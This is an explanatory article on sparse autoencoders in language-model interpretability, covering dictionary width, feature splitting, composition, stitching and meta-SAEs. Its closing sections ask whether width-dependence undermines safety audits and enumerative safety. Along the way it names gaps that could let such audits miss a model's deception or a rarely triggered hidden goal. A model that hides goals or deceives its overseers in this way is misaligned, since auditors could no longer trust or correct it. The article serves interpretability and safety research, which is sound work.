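# Does the lack of a privileged feature grain undermine interpretability with sparse dictionaries?

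## Sparse dictionaries, their width, and what auditors use them for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to redescribe the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. At each step, that state is a long list of numbers, which the autoencoder rebuilds from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Many entries match things a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, so people who check models for deception or hidden goals have hoped to find entries for those too. But the researcher chooses the number of entries in advance, and that choice changes which concepts the dictionary contains. A large dictionary may have dozens of entries for a topic that a small one covers with a single entry, and nobody has shown that any size is the right one. Researchers disagree about whether this undermines the method for safety work or matters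 no more than a biologist's choice between sorting animals by family and sorting them by genus.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations. A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and each number is the output of one unit, or neuron. Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, which makes the model harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

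One proposed cause of such mixed ("polysemantic") neurons is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. This works when features are rare. Suppose a single number has to carry two features, and the network adds 1 for French text and subtracts 1 for a mention of a dog. A positive value then means French and a negative value means a dog. The scheme fails only for a French text about a dog, which gives zero, as a text with neither feature does. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. By their formula, if each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, a readout that treats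 positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance in each. They also caution that mixed neurons alone do not prove superposition, because two neurons will each respond to both of two features that are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

### What the autoencoder computes

If features are directions, somebody has to find the directions, and nobody knows them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder looks for them with two equations. Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes

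$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The equation on the left is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a list of offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$, and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, to zero. The output $f(x)$ has $m$ entries, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. The decoder, on the right, turns those entries into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. Column $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in activation space, so $\hat{x}$ is the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its entry $f_i(x)$. The dictionary is the list of the $m$ directions, and $m$ is normally much larger than $n$.

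Training consists in making the following loss small over billions of activation vectors:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ measures how much of the dictionary is in use on this input, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues defined $S$ as the sum of the active entries (the L1 penalty). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of dictionaries from Google DeepMind, defined it as the number of active entries.

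Training sets the two matrices and the two offsets. In the Gemma Scope design, it also sets a threshold for each entry. The researcher chooses everything else: the layer, the text, the form of $\sigma$ and $S$, the width $m$, and the coefficient $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ indirectly controls L0, the average number of entries active on one input. Some designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active entries directly.

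The loss does not determine the dictionary's width, $m$. A wider dictionary can always copy a narrower one and leave the spare entries unused, so the best attainable loss never gets worse as $m$ grows. Experiments on small models show the same pattern, at least at the widths tried so far. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, doubling the width each time from 768 entries to 98,304. Reconstruction error fell at every doubling, from 2.72 at the smallest width to 1.14 at the largest. The gains shrank each time, but the error was still falling at the largest width. Bricken and colleagues looked for a criterion outside the loss, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together, and found that it did not generally track either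 sparsity or how interpretable the entries seemed.

Researchers tend to train dictionaries at several widths and let users choose. Lieberum and colleagues published dictionaries at seven widths for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The widths range from about 16,000 entries to about a million, with several sparsity levels at each.

### Latents are not yet features

Early papers used the word "feature" both for an entry in the dictionary and for whatever the model itself represents. This usage assumes that the entries match what the model represents, which the method is supposed to show. Lieberum and colleagues therefore called the entries latents, and most careful writers now do the same. A latent is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its rule for when it is active. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, which a latent may capture well, badly or not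 at all.

Whoever trains a dictionary chooses its number of latents, $m$, but the number of features in the trained model is unknown, if there is a definite number. Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 30 million latents across more than 400 dictionaries, and its makers warn that many probably overlap, so the total doesn't show that Gemma 2 has 30 million features.

### Base64 and the hope of "true features"

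Bricken and colleagues, whose work made the method popular, saw the effect of width when they trained increasingly wide dictionaries on a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active on base64, a scheme that writes binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. With 4,096 latents, three latents were. One fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. The third looked arbitrary until they noticed that it fired on strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384 latents, many more were active on base64. The researchers called this feature splitting.

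The finer latents were meaningful. The one for digits predicted nearly the same next tokens as the one for letters, but gave digits a much lower score. The researchers traced this to tokenization. Two consecutive digits normally become a single token, so the token after a digit token will not be a digit. The 512-latent dictionary does not show this distinction, although the model's predictions reflect it.

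From cases like this they conjectured that there may be an idealised set of features that the method would return with no limit on dictionary size. These "true features" would sit in tight clusters, and a dictionary too small to hold them all would return one blurred latent per cluster. If so, width would determine resolution. Choosing exactly the right width would matter less than it seems, and a narrow dictionary would summarise a wide one.

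They had limited confidence in this conjecture. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also allowed that "how many features are there?" might not be a well-posed question. If a model represents some quantity as a continuous curve or surface in activation space, then no finite list of directions describes it uniquely, which might be why features kept splitting. The conjecture dates from 2023 and concerns a one-layer model, and much of the later argument is about whether it was right.

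### Grain, and what a canonical set would be

A dictionary's grain is the breadth of the concepts its latents represent. For example, a latent for "a digit in base64 text" is finer-grained than one for "base64 text". A grain would be privileged if the model's own structure made it the correct one, regardless of what the researcher wants the dictionary for. An auditor may well find one grain more useful than another for a given job, but that does not make it privileged.

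Leask and colleagues set a more exacting standard. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no rival versions), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler meaningful ones). These requirements can fail one at a time, as their own illustration makes easy to see. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes:

- A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, is complete and atomic. A blue square activates two latents.
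- A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, is complete as well, but "blue square" breaks down into "blue" and "square". It is also sparser, since a blue square now activates one latent, and the penalty term in the loss therefore favours it. The merging of independent features in this way is composition.
- Take "triangle" out of the six-latent dictionary and what remains is atomic but incomplete.

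A list of latents is not unique if other lists work equally well. Shi and colleagues report that the latents that recur across dictionaries depend on width, training objective and even random initialization.

The coloured shapes show that a narrower concept need not be more atomic, since "blue square" is narrower than "blue" but less atomic. Describing a wider dictionary as simply having higher resolution leaves out that its features can become less atomic as they become finer-grained.

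The three failures are not equally strong evidence against a privileged grain. An incomplete dictionary may have the right grain and only lack entries. A dictionary full of composites may show only that the sparsity penalty is a poor guide to a structure that does exist. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different widths (stitching), and atomicity by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first (a meta-SAE). They concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units at any single width, but they left open whether such units exist.

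### What an audit can claim

A safety audit examines a model for hidden goals, deception or other dangerous properties. Lieberum and colleagues listed preventing deception by autonomous AI agents among the hoped-for uses of interpretability, but said that many open problems with sparse autoencoders had to be solved first. An auditor would run the model on chosen texts, see which latents become active, read other passages that activate them, and edit some of the latents to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The auditor might then claim that a dangerous feature is present, that none exists, that the dictionary covers the model, or that one model differs from another. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and grain may matter to some of them but not others.

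To claim that a dangerous feature is present, an auditor needs one good latent. For example, Bricken and colleagues tested a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) say that a claim about the model's actual mechanism also needs controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways that could produce the same effect. They describe an experiment in which editing a model's activations changed its answer through a route that the model had not been using before the edit. An auditor using a dictionary of any width could mistake such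 a route for the model's actual mechanism.

Enumerative safety, the hope of showing a model safe by listing all its features, depends on a different kind of claim, that no dangerous feature exists. An inactive latent is poor evidence for this claim. The Arabic latent failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent fired in exactly those places, so anyone watching only the main latent would have missed them. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the general point that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent, because splitting can spread a concept over several latents, and in absorption a specialised latent takes over cases from a general one. A weak score from a linear probe does not prove absence either. Such a probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen property, and if it works by a weighted sum alone,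 it can explain at most half the variance of either feature in the French-and-dog code above, however rare the features are.

Bricken and colleagues described how much of a model a dictionary covers as the question they were least able to answer. They replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, compared with deleting the layer's output altogether. By that measure, the dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advised treating both figures with considerable caution because they expected a long tail of features, with ever more of them needed to explain what was left. A property that appears on only one input in a million, as a hidden goal might, hardly affects an average like this.

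Shi and colleagues collected several other measures of coverage from Anthropic's reports, and the results differ widely. For Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries at each of three widths explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In an 18-layer model, researchers used a related kind of dictionary to trace paths of influence from input to output, and 39% of the weighted influence ran through the part that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that such tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These figures have different denominators and can't be converted into one another, so the claim that a dictionary covers a model means little unless the auditor specifies the measure.

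An auditor comparing two models, for instance before and after a round of training, needs to list only what changed, but two dictionaries can differ even when the models do not. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that were identical except for their random starting points, and matched each latent from one with its closest counterpart from the other. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. For the poor matches, they suggested that either the models had learned different features or the dictionaries had split the same features differently. A crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once, is meant to avoid such differences in splitting by using one set of latents for both. Shi and colleagues report that researchers later traced some of the latents that had seemed exclusive to one model to the crosscoder's training objective,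 without estimating how many. A crosscoder with a revised objective still picked out the behavioural difference the researchers expected to find.

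## What changes when a dictionary is made wider

A wider dictionary can show the same concepts in more detail, as with the base64 latents, but it can also represent concepts that a narrower one appears to miss. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Feature splitting appeared again, with one latent for San Francisco in the narrowest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the widest. But the two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and the narrowest had nothing similar in that region of activation space.

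A wider dictionary subdivides some concepts and adds others. The difference matters because someone looking for a particular concept can often use a latent that is too broad, but has nothing to use if the concept is missing from the dictionary. Leask and colleagues developed a way to distinguish added concepts from subdivided ones, and in the process found some latents in the wider dictionary that seemed to merge several from the narrower one.

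### Stitching two dictionaries together

Their method, stitching, starts with a comparison of directions. Two dictionaries trained on the same layer have their directions in the same activation space, so a researcher can measure the angle between any two of them. For a latent with direction $d_i$ in the wider dictionary, the best match among the directions $d'_j$ of the narrower one has the cosine similarity

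$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the narrower dictionary contains the same direction, and a value of 0 means its closest direction is at right angles to it. Researchers could also compare when two latents are active, as Bricken and colleagues did, but that takes much more computation. For close matches, the two measures largely agree.

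The next step is to insert the latent into the narrower dictionary, without retraining, and measure the reconstruction error. The latent keeps its encoder weights and direction, and adds one term to the sum that forms the reconstruction. If the narrower dictionary had no way to represent what the latent stands for, the extra term brings the sum closer to the original vector and the error falls. But the error rises if the dictionary already had a latent for it, because the sum then counts the same thing twice.

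*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask's earlier write-up of the work, gives an example of each from the two narrowest GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. Both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The wider dictionary also has a latent for "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower one, with a similarity of 0.35, is a latent for words like "suggest" and "note". Both dictionaries had higher error on text where the "make sure" latent was active than on other text, by 0.29 for the wider dictionary and 0.59 for the narrower one.

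The researchers called a latent novel if its best match was no higher than 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel, or 43%. Only 6% were novel when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, so variation between training runs explains little of the difference. Bussmann and Leask then inserted each of the 1,536 latents into the narrower dictionary, one at a time:

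| Group | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

Almost every novel latent added new information, but so did nearly a third of the reconstruction latents, which were supposed to repeat what the narrower dictionary already had. Counting by error instead of angle would give 909 latents with new information, not 657. Bussmann and Leask describe their threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because the effect on the error changed sign at roughly that value for most latents.

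Leask and colleagues repeated the test on two of the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, where the change came at about 0.4. A latent whose best match is 0.5 therefore counts as novel in GPT-2 Small but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so the two models' shares of novel latents can't be compared.

The finding that the narrower dictionary is incomplete doesn't depend on the exact threshold. When Bussmann and Leask inserted all 657 novel latents into it together, its error fell by almost 10%. The wider dictionary's error is 18% lower than the narrower one's, so the inserted latents recovered about half of the difference without retraining.

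Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents, so the researchers swapped them in rather than adding them. They linked a latent in the narrow dictionary to one in the wide dictionary wherever their similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. In some groups, one latent simply splits into several. For example, the 768-latent dictionary has a latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, along with a few that cover several days. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions.

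When made one at a time, most swaps raised the error and almost all lowered L0. When the researchers first added the novel latents and then made the swaps in sequence, the error fell on average in both stages, which let them move smoothly from the narrower dictionary to the wider one. Reconstruction latents therefore mostly make a dictionary sparser, while novel latents mostly make it more accurate.

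Bussmann and Leask also tried leaving the swaps out. They began with the narrowest dictionary, went up through the other sizes adding only latents that had no close match among those already collected, and retrained the directions. A collection of 40,214 latents made this way had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. But these collections have many more latents active at once, and any dictionary can reconstruct better if it uses more latents per input. One collection with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar width. The lower error therefore doesn't show that more than half of the widest dictionary is redundant.

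### How rare a concept can be

Stitching shows that a narrow dictionary lacks something, but it doesn't predict what. Templeton and colleagues had already found that whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept depends heavily on how often the concept appears in text. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

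Even the widest dictionary had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To see what separated the concepts with latents from those without, they tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common ones nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below

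$$\frac{1}{m_{\text{alive}}},$$

where $m_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The rule held for all three dictionaries. About 65% of the latents in the widest one were never active in the sample, which left about 12 million, so its even chance came at a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, some eighty times as many.

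That last figure is an extrapolation, and the rule behind it has some weaknesses. The researchers counted mentions by searching for a single word, so the count for the element lead includes the verb. A latent for something mentioned once in 12 million tokens could easily stay inactive through a sample of ten million, which makes the number of live latents uncertain too. All the concepts they tested were things with one-word names. A word search can't measure the frequency of a concept like "hiding one's intentions", which may not follow the same rule.

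Templeton and colleagues add that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. If a dictionary had one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, the two together would identify New York City. A latent for New York City in a wider dictionary would then add no new information.

### Why the loss favours "blue square"

New York City relates to those two latents as "blue square" relates to "blue" and "square" in the network with three colours and three shapes. The coloured shapes are simple enough that we can work out exactly what lowers the loss. Let $d_{\text{blue}}$ and $d_{\text{square}}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let a blue square produce the activation vector $x = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$.

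In the six-latent dictionary, the two latents active on this input each have the value 1. The reconstruction is perfect, and L0 and the L1 penalty are both 2.

In the nine-latent dictionary, only one latent is active. Directions normally have length 1, so its direction is $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ and its value is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect again, but L0 falls to 1 and the L1 penalty falls to 1.41. The loss is therefore lower by $\lambda$ if the penalty counts active latents and by about $0.59\lambda$ if it sums their values, although the nine-latent dictionary carries no information that the six-latent one lacks.

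The nine-latent dictionary needs three more latents than the six-latent one, but the loss does not penalise the extra latents. With ten colours and ten shapes, the choice would be between 20 latents and 100, and a narrow dictionary might not have room for 100. Greater width therefore makes room for composition, in which each latent represents a colour-shape pair, and the sparsity penalty favours it.

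This argument concerns the best possible loss, which training might not reach. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested it on a tiny network whose true features they had chosen. There were two sets of two features, and every input contained one feature from each set. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's activations usually learned pairs of features, one from each set. A few runs found the single features, but other runs with the same settings found pairs and reached a lower loss. The autoencoders learned the pairs more cleanly when the two features in a pair varied in strength independently, even though one latent with fixed proportions cannot rebuild every mixture.

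Anders, Neo and colleagues raise the objection that if features only ever occur in pairs, the pairs may be the natural units of the data. So they also trained autoencoders on data in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. These autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably.

It is less clear how far this applies to language. Two sets of two features give as many pairs as single features, but two sets of a hundred would give 10,000 pairs, each rare. Anders, Neo and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features in such cases, though they had not tested this. Their experiment shows that the penalty can produce composition, and it doesn't measure how common composition is in a real model.

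In real models, stitching gave Leask and colleagues a first hint that widening a dictionary does more than split concepts. If it only split them, each latent in the wide dictionary would have one parent in the narrow one, but some were highly similar to several narrow latents. They took this as a sign that those wide latents were compositions, and looked for a way to decompose them.

### Taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

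Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained only on the directions of another SAE's latents, not on text or activations. Their training data was the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 Small dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four of them per direction. With so few entries, it could not store each direction separately and had to learn parts that many latents share.

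The best-known result is the breakdown of a latent for Albert Einstein. Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024), list the six meta-latents active on it, and next to them the six latents from a narrower dictionary, with 3,072 entries, whose directions are closest to the Einstein direction:

| Meta-latents active on "Einstein" | Activation | Closest latents in the 3,072-wide dictionary | Cosine similarity |
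|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany and Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

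The researchers' explanation is the same as for the blue square. Text about Einstein nearly always involves a famous German scientist, so using one latent that combines the directions for "famous", "German" and "scientist" is sparser than using a separate latent for each.

The two lists in the table also overlap a good deal, and the overlap is not limited to Einstein. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from the four narrowest dictionaries and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE rebuilt the wide latents almost as well as before. Many latents in the wide dictionary are therefore approximately sums of latents that a narrow dictionary would have found. Meta-latents and narrow latents agree less on which wide latents belong together. When the researchers linked wide latents that share a meta-latent, then linked them again by their similarity to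 the same narrow latent, only about 29% of the links were the same.

Einstein is a hand-picked example, so Leask and colleagues also ran a blind test on 1,000 latents chosen at random. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. Then, given only the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent, it had to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The test is fairly easy, because the four wrong answers came from random latents and a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to rule them out. The result shows that meta-latents are related to the latent they are active on, but not that together they capture its full meaning.

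The parts don't fully account for the latents, since the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in their directions. What is left of the Einstein latent might be something specific to Einstein that has no parts, or a larger meta-SAE might break it down further. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask leave both possibilities open and do not claim to have found the true atoms. They chose the meta-SAE's width after limited experimentation, and they point out that a meta-SAE as wide as the original dictionary would simply learn the same latents again. So the method can show that a latent has parts, but the researcher's choice of width still affects which parts it has.

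They saw the same kind of structure when a latent split. In a dictionary with 24,576 latents, one latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In a dictionary with 49,152, it had split into seven latents. The one for "talk" as a noun combined the talking meta-latent with one for verbs used as nouns. The one for "talk" at the start of a sentence combined it with one for imperatives. The finer latents look like the old concept plus a modifier. Part of this may be an artefact of training one meta-SAE on dictionaries of eight widths at once. The researchers suspect that broad latents got their own meta-latents because similar latents appeared in several of the dictionaries.

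A reader of the post questioned whether having parts means that a latent is not atomic. The reader argued that a small, lossy meta-SAE could probably find parts even in an ideal dictionary, by discarding whatever is rare. One of the contributors replied that the directions in an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was not sure that such a dictionary is possible or even desirable. The disagreement is over what counts as an atom. If a model stores Einstein as one unit and places it near other scientists because it treats them alike, a meta-SAE will find a shared "scientist" part, but one could still reasonably call Einstein a basic unit. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask allow something close to this when they compare latents and meta-latents to different levels of description in the natural sciences.

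One useful test is whether the model uses the parts separately. The same post describes a small experiment on facts about cities. When the researchers replaced the latent for Tokyo with the latent for Paris, GPT-2 Small's preferred answers for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency all changed to those for Paris. They then removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents and added one from Paris, which stands for features of words in Romance languages. This changed the language to French and the currency to the euro, but the country stayed Japan and the continent Asia. This is better evidence than descriptions alone, because it concerns the model's output. But the researchers found the edit by trying every combination of meta-latents, and most combinations of facts could not be changed separately. One edit that moved Tokyo to France relied on a meta-latent for words containing "-us", and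 nobody could explain why.

In an informal follow-up, another researcher tested what text activates latents picked at random from a Gemma Scope dictionary. ChatGPT broke each latent's description into five components and wrote three sentences for each component, and the researcher checked whether the sentences activated the latent. About 35% of the latents activated for all five components. Others were narrower than their descriptions suggested. One, labelled as Danish history and politics, was active mostly on text about war, especially the German occupation. Around a third didn't activate at all, partly because ChatGPT, for example, wrote about curly braces instead of typing them.

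The follow-up's result is a reason for caution about descriptions more than about meta-SAEs. It tested which inputs activate a latent, while a meta-SAE decomposes the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. An Einstein latent can have a "German" component in its direction without being active on every text about Germany. But the 73% in the matching test also depends on machine-written descriptions, and if many of them are too broad, it is hard to know how much the test measured.

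Leask and colleagues stitched dictionaries for only two small models, trained their meta-SAEs on just one of those models, and tested dictionaries far narrower than those Templeton and colleagues used. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) has since applied the idea to somewhat larger models and used it in training. Levinson trains the dictionary and the meta-SAE together, and adds a penalty to the dictionary's loss when the meta-SAE can easily rebuild one of the dictionary's directions, to encourage latents with fewer parts in common.

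On GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the same model, the gains were modest. The average correlation between the activity of two latents fell by 7.5%. An automated score for how well descriptions fit the latents rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and 51.6% of matched latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. An ordinary dictionary had one latent for "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The changes on Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction, but Levinson treats those results as provisional because the dictionaries were not fully trained.

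Levinson says that Einstein may still deserve a dictionary entry, and he does not assume that every latent with parts is a mistake. The strongest penalty he tried on GPT-2 Large increased both the correlations between latents and the reconstruction error. He attributes this to the penalty pushing directions apart even when what they share reflects real structure in the data.

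## The view that width-dependent grain undermines auditing

Dictionary width matters most when an auditor wants to show that a model does not represent something. If a dictionary has no latent for deception, the model may not represent deception, or it may represent deception without the dictionary having learned a latent for it. No single source sets out the full argument that this ambiguity undermines auditing. Its parts come mainly from Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) and experiments by Leask and colleagues. All of these researchers draw narrower conclusions.

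### Enumerative safety and the complete list

The argument's main target is enumerative safety, the hope of clearing a model by listing all its features. Anthropic researchers proposed it in their 2022 work on superposition, and Chris Olah returned to it in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal essay on the field's long-term goals. Olah wants to be able to say that a model will never lie to or manipulate people. Machine learning researchers normally measure a model's average performance on familiar kinds of data, which is poor evidence about its worst-case behavior on unfamiliar kinds. Auditors can't test every input, but they might be able to go through a complete set of features, and so in some sense cover everything the model does. Olah calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" and says it would require both solving superposition and scaling interpretability to large models.

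A complete list of features is appealing partly because the auditor would not have to know what to look for. A behavioural test or a linear probe starts from a danger that somebody has thought of, while a complete list would also include dangers that nobody has.

The list has to be complete because finding even a million harmless features doesn't rule out a dangerous one. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and a goal that a model acts on only in unusual circumstances would be rare.

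Even with a complete list of features, an auditor could not expect to show that the model has no deception feature. A model with broad knowledge of the world has to represent deception, because people deceive one another and write about it. It would be more useful to show that none of the model's deception features affects how it computes its answers to users. For that, the auditor needs to find every deception feature and every pathway leading from it.

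Smith, who works on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was giving his own views, argues that enumerative safety depends on two assumptions. The first is that models represent everything as directions in activation space, and the second is that each of these directions has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Smith thinks there is good evidence that models represent many things as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way or that every direction has a meaning people would recognise.

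He raises the issue of grain as part of his doubts about single meanings. He asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether a model should represent "greyhound" with its own feature or as a variation on "dog". He isn't sure that the world decomposes naturally into simple concepts.

### The argument premise by premise

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

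1. Some audits conclude from absence: the auditor finds no latent for a dangerous property and infers that the model does not have it.
2. Absence is always absence from one particular dictionary, with a particular width.
3. No width is privileged.
4. Dictionaries of different widths do not translate into each other without loss.
5. Therefore, the conclusion of such an audit depends on the auditor's choice of width.

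Enumerative safety relies on inferring from the absence of features. So does any claim that a dictionary covers a model, since it implies that nothing important is missing. A feature's absence is, almost by definition, relative to a dictionary. An auditor can search several dictionaries, but they are still a finite list that somebody chose.

The claim that no width is privileged could mean that models have no privileged grain, or that they have one and no known choice of width finds it. Smith leans towards the first reading. Till assumes that a model has "true features", which he loosely defines as directions that each stand for one thing, affect the model's output in an understandable way, and are atomic. He worries that the loss can favour a dictionary that misses some of them.

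Suppose a model has three features. A and B are common and often occur together, while C is rare. A dictionary with three latents could have one for each feature. Or it could have one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the two together, with nothing for C. If every feature has strength 1 and the penalty counts active latents, this second dictionary saves $\lambda$ whenever A and B occur together, because one latent is active instead of two. Whenever C occurs by itself, the squared error is 1, but no latent is active, so the net cost is $1 - \lambda$. The dictionary without C therefore has the lower loss if

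$$p_{AB}\,\lambda > p_C\,(1-\lambda),$$

where $p_{AB}$ is how often A and B occur together and $p_C$ is how often C occurs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this happens once the pair is more than nine times as common as C.

If A and B always occurred in the same proportions, a fourth latent would represent C. But if their proportions vary, a latent for a different mixture of A and B might lower the loss more than a latent for C would. A real model would have many common features and many possible mixtures of them, so widening the dictionary might add latents for a great many mixtures before it added one for a particular rare feature. Till points out that knowing the true number of features wouldn't solve this, because a dictionary of exactly that width could still contain mixtures in place of rare features.

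This gives Till a different explanation of feature splitting from that of Bricken and colleagues. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while their 16,384-latent dictionary had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They conjectured that finer latents like these were closer to the model's true features. Till suggests that the model may instead have separate features for the word "the", for mathematics and for topology, and that a wider dictionary has room for more specific combinations of them.

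Till thought the problem might be fixable by adding a penalty on latents whose directions are close together. A reader tried a version of this on a one-layer model and reported that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. The small drop doesn't show that the resulting latents are the true features. If Till is right, the lack of a privileged width is a fault in the training method that somebody may correct, though auditors using today's dictionaries still have the problem. If Smith's doubts are justified, a better method won't help them, because there is no correct grain to find.

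Leask and colleagues find no canonical units at any single width, and conclude only that researchers should try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. The tasks they mention are probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering (changing its behaviour by editing its activations). In each, a researcher can measure how well a dictionary works and keep the best one. Someone looking for an unknown danger has no such measure, because a dictionary that finds nothing could be the best or the worst of the set. Choosing by task is sensible, but it gives an auditor no way to decide which width to trust when claiming that a danger is absent.

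The argument needs the premise about translation because an arbitrary choice can be harmless. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, is harmless because each converts exactly into the other. Dictionaries of different widths do not convert exactly, since stitching showed that a wider one contains information that a narrower one lacks. But if that were the only loss, it would follow only that auditors should use the widest dictionary available.

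The problem persists at greater widths only if the wider dictionary also loses something, which composition could cause. In the coloured-shapes example from Smith's essay, the nine-latent dictionary has no latent for "blue". An auditor can recover "blue" by grouping three of the latents, but has to know which three, which is easy with nine latents and much harder with nine million.

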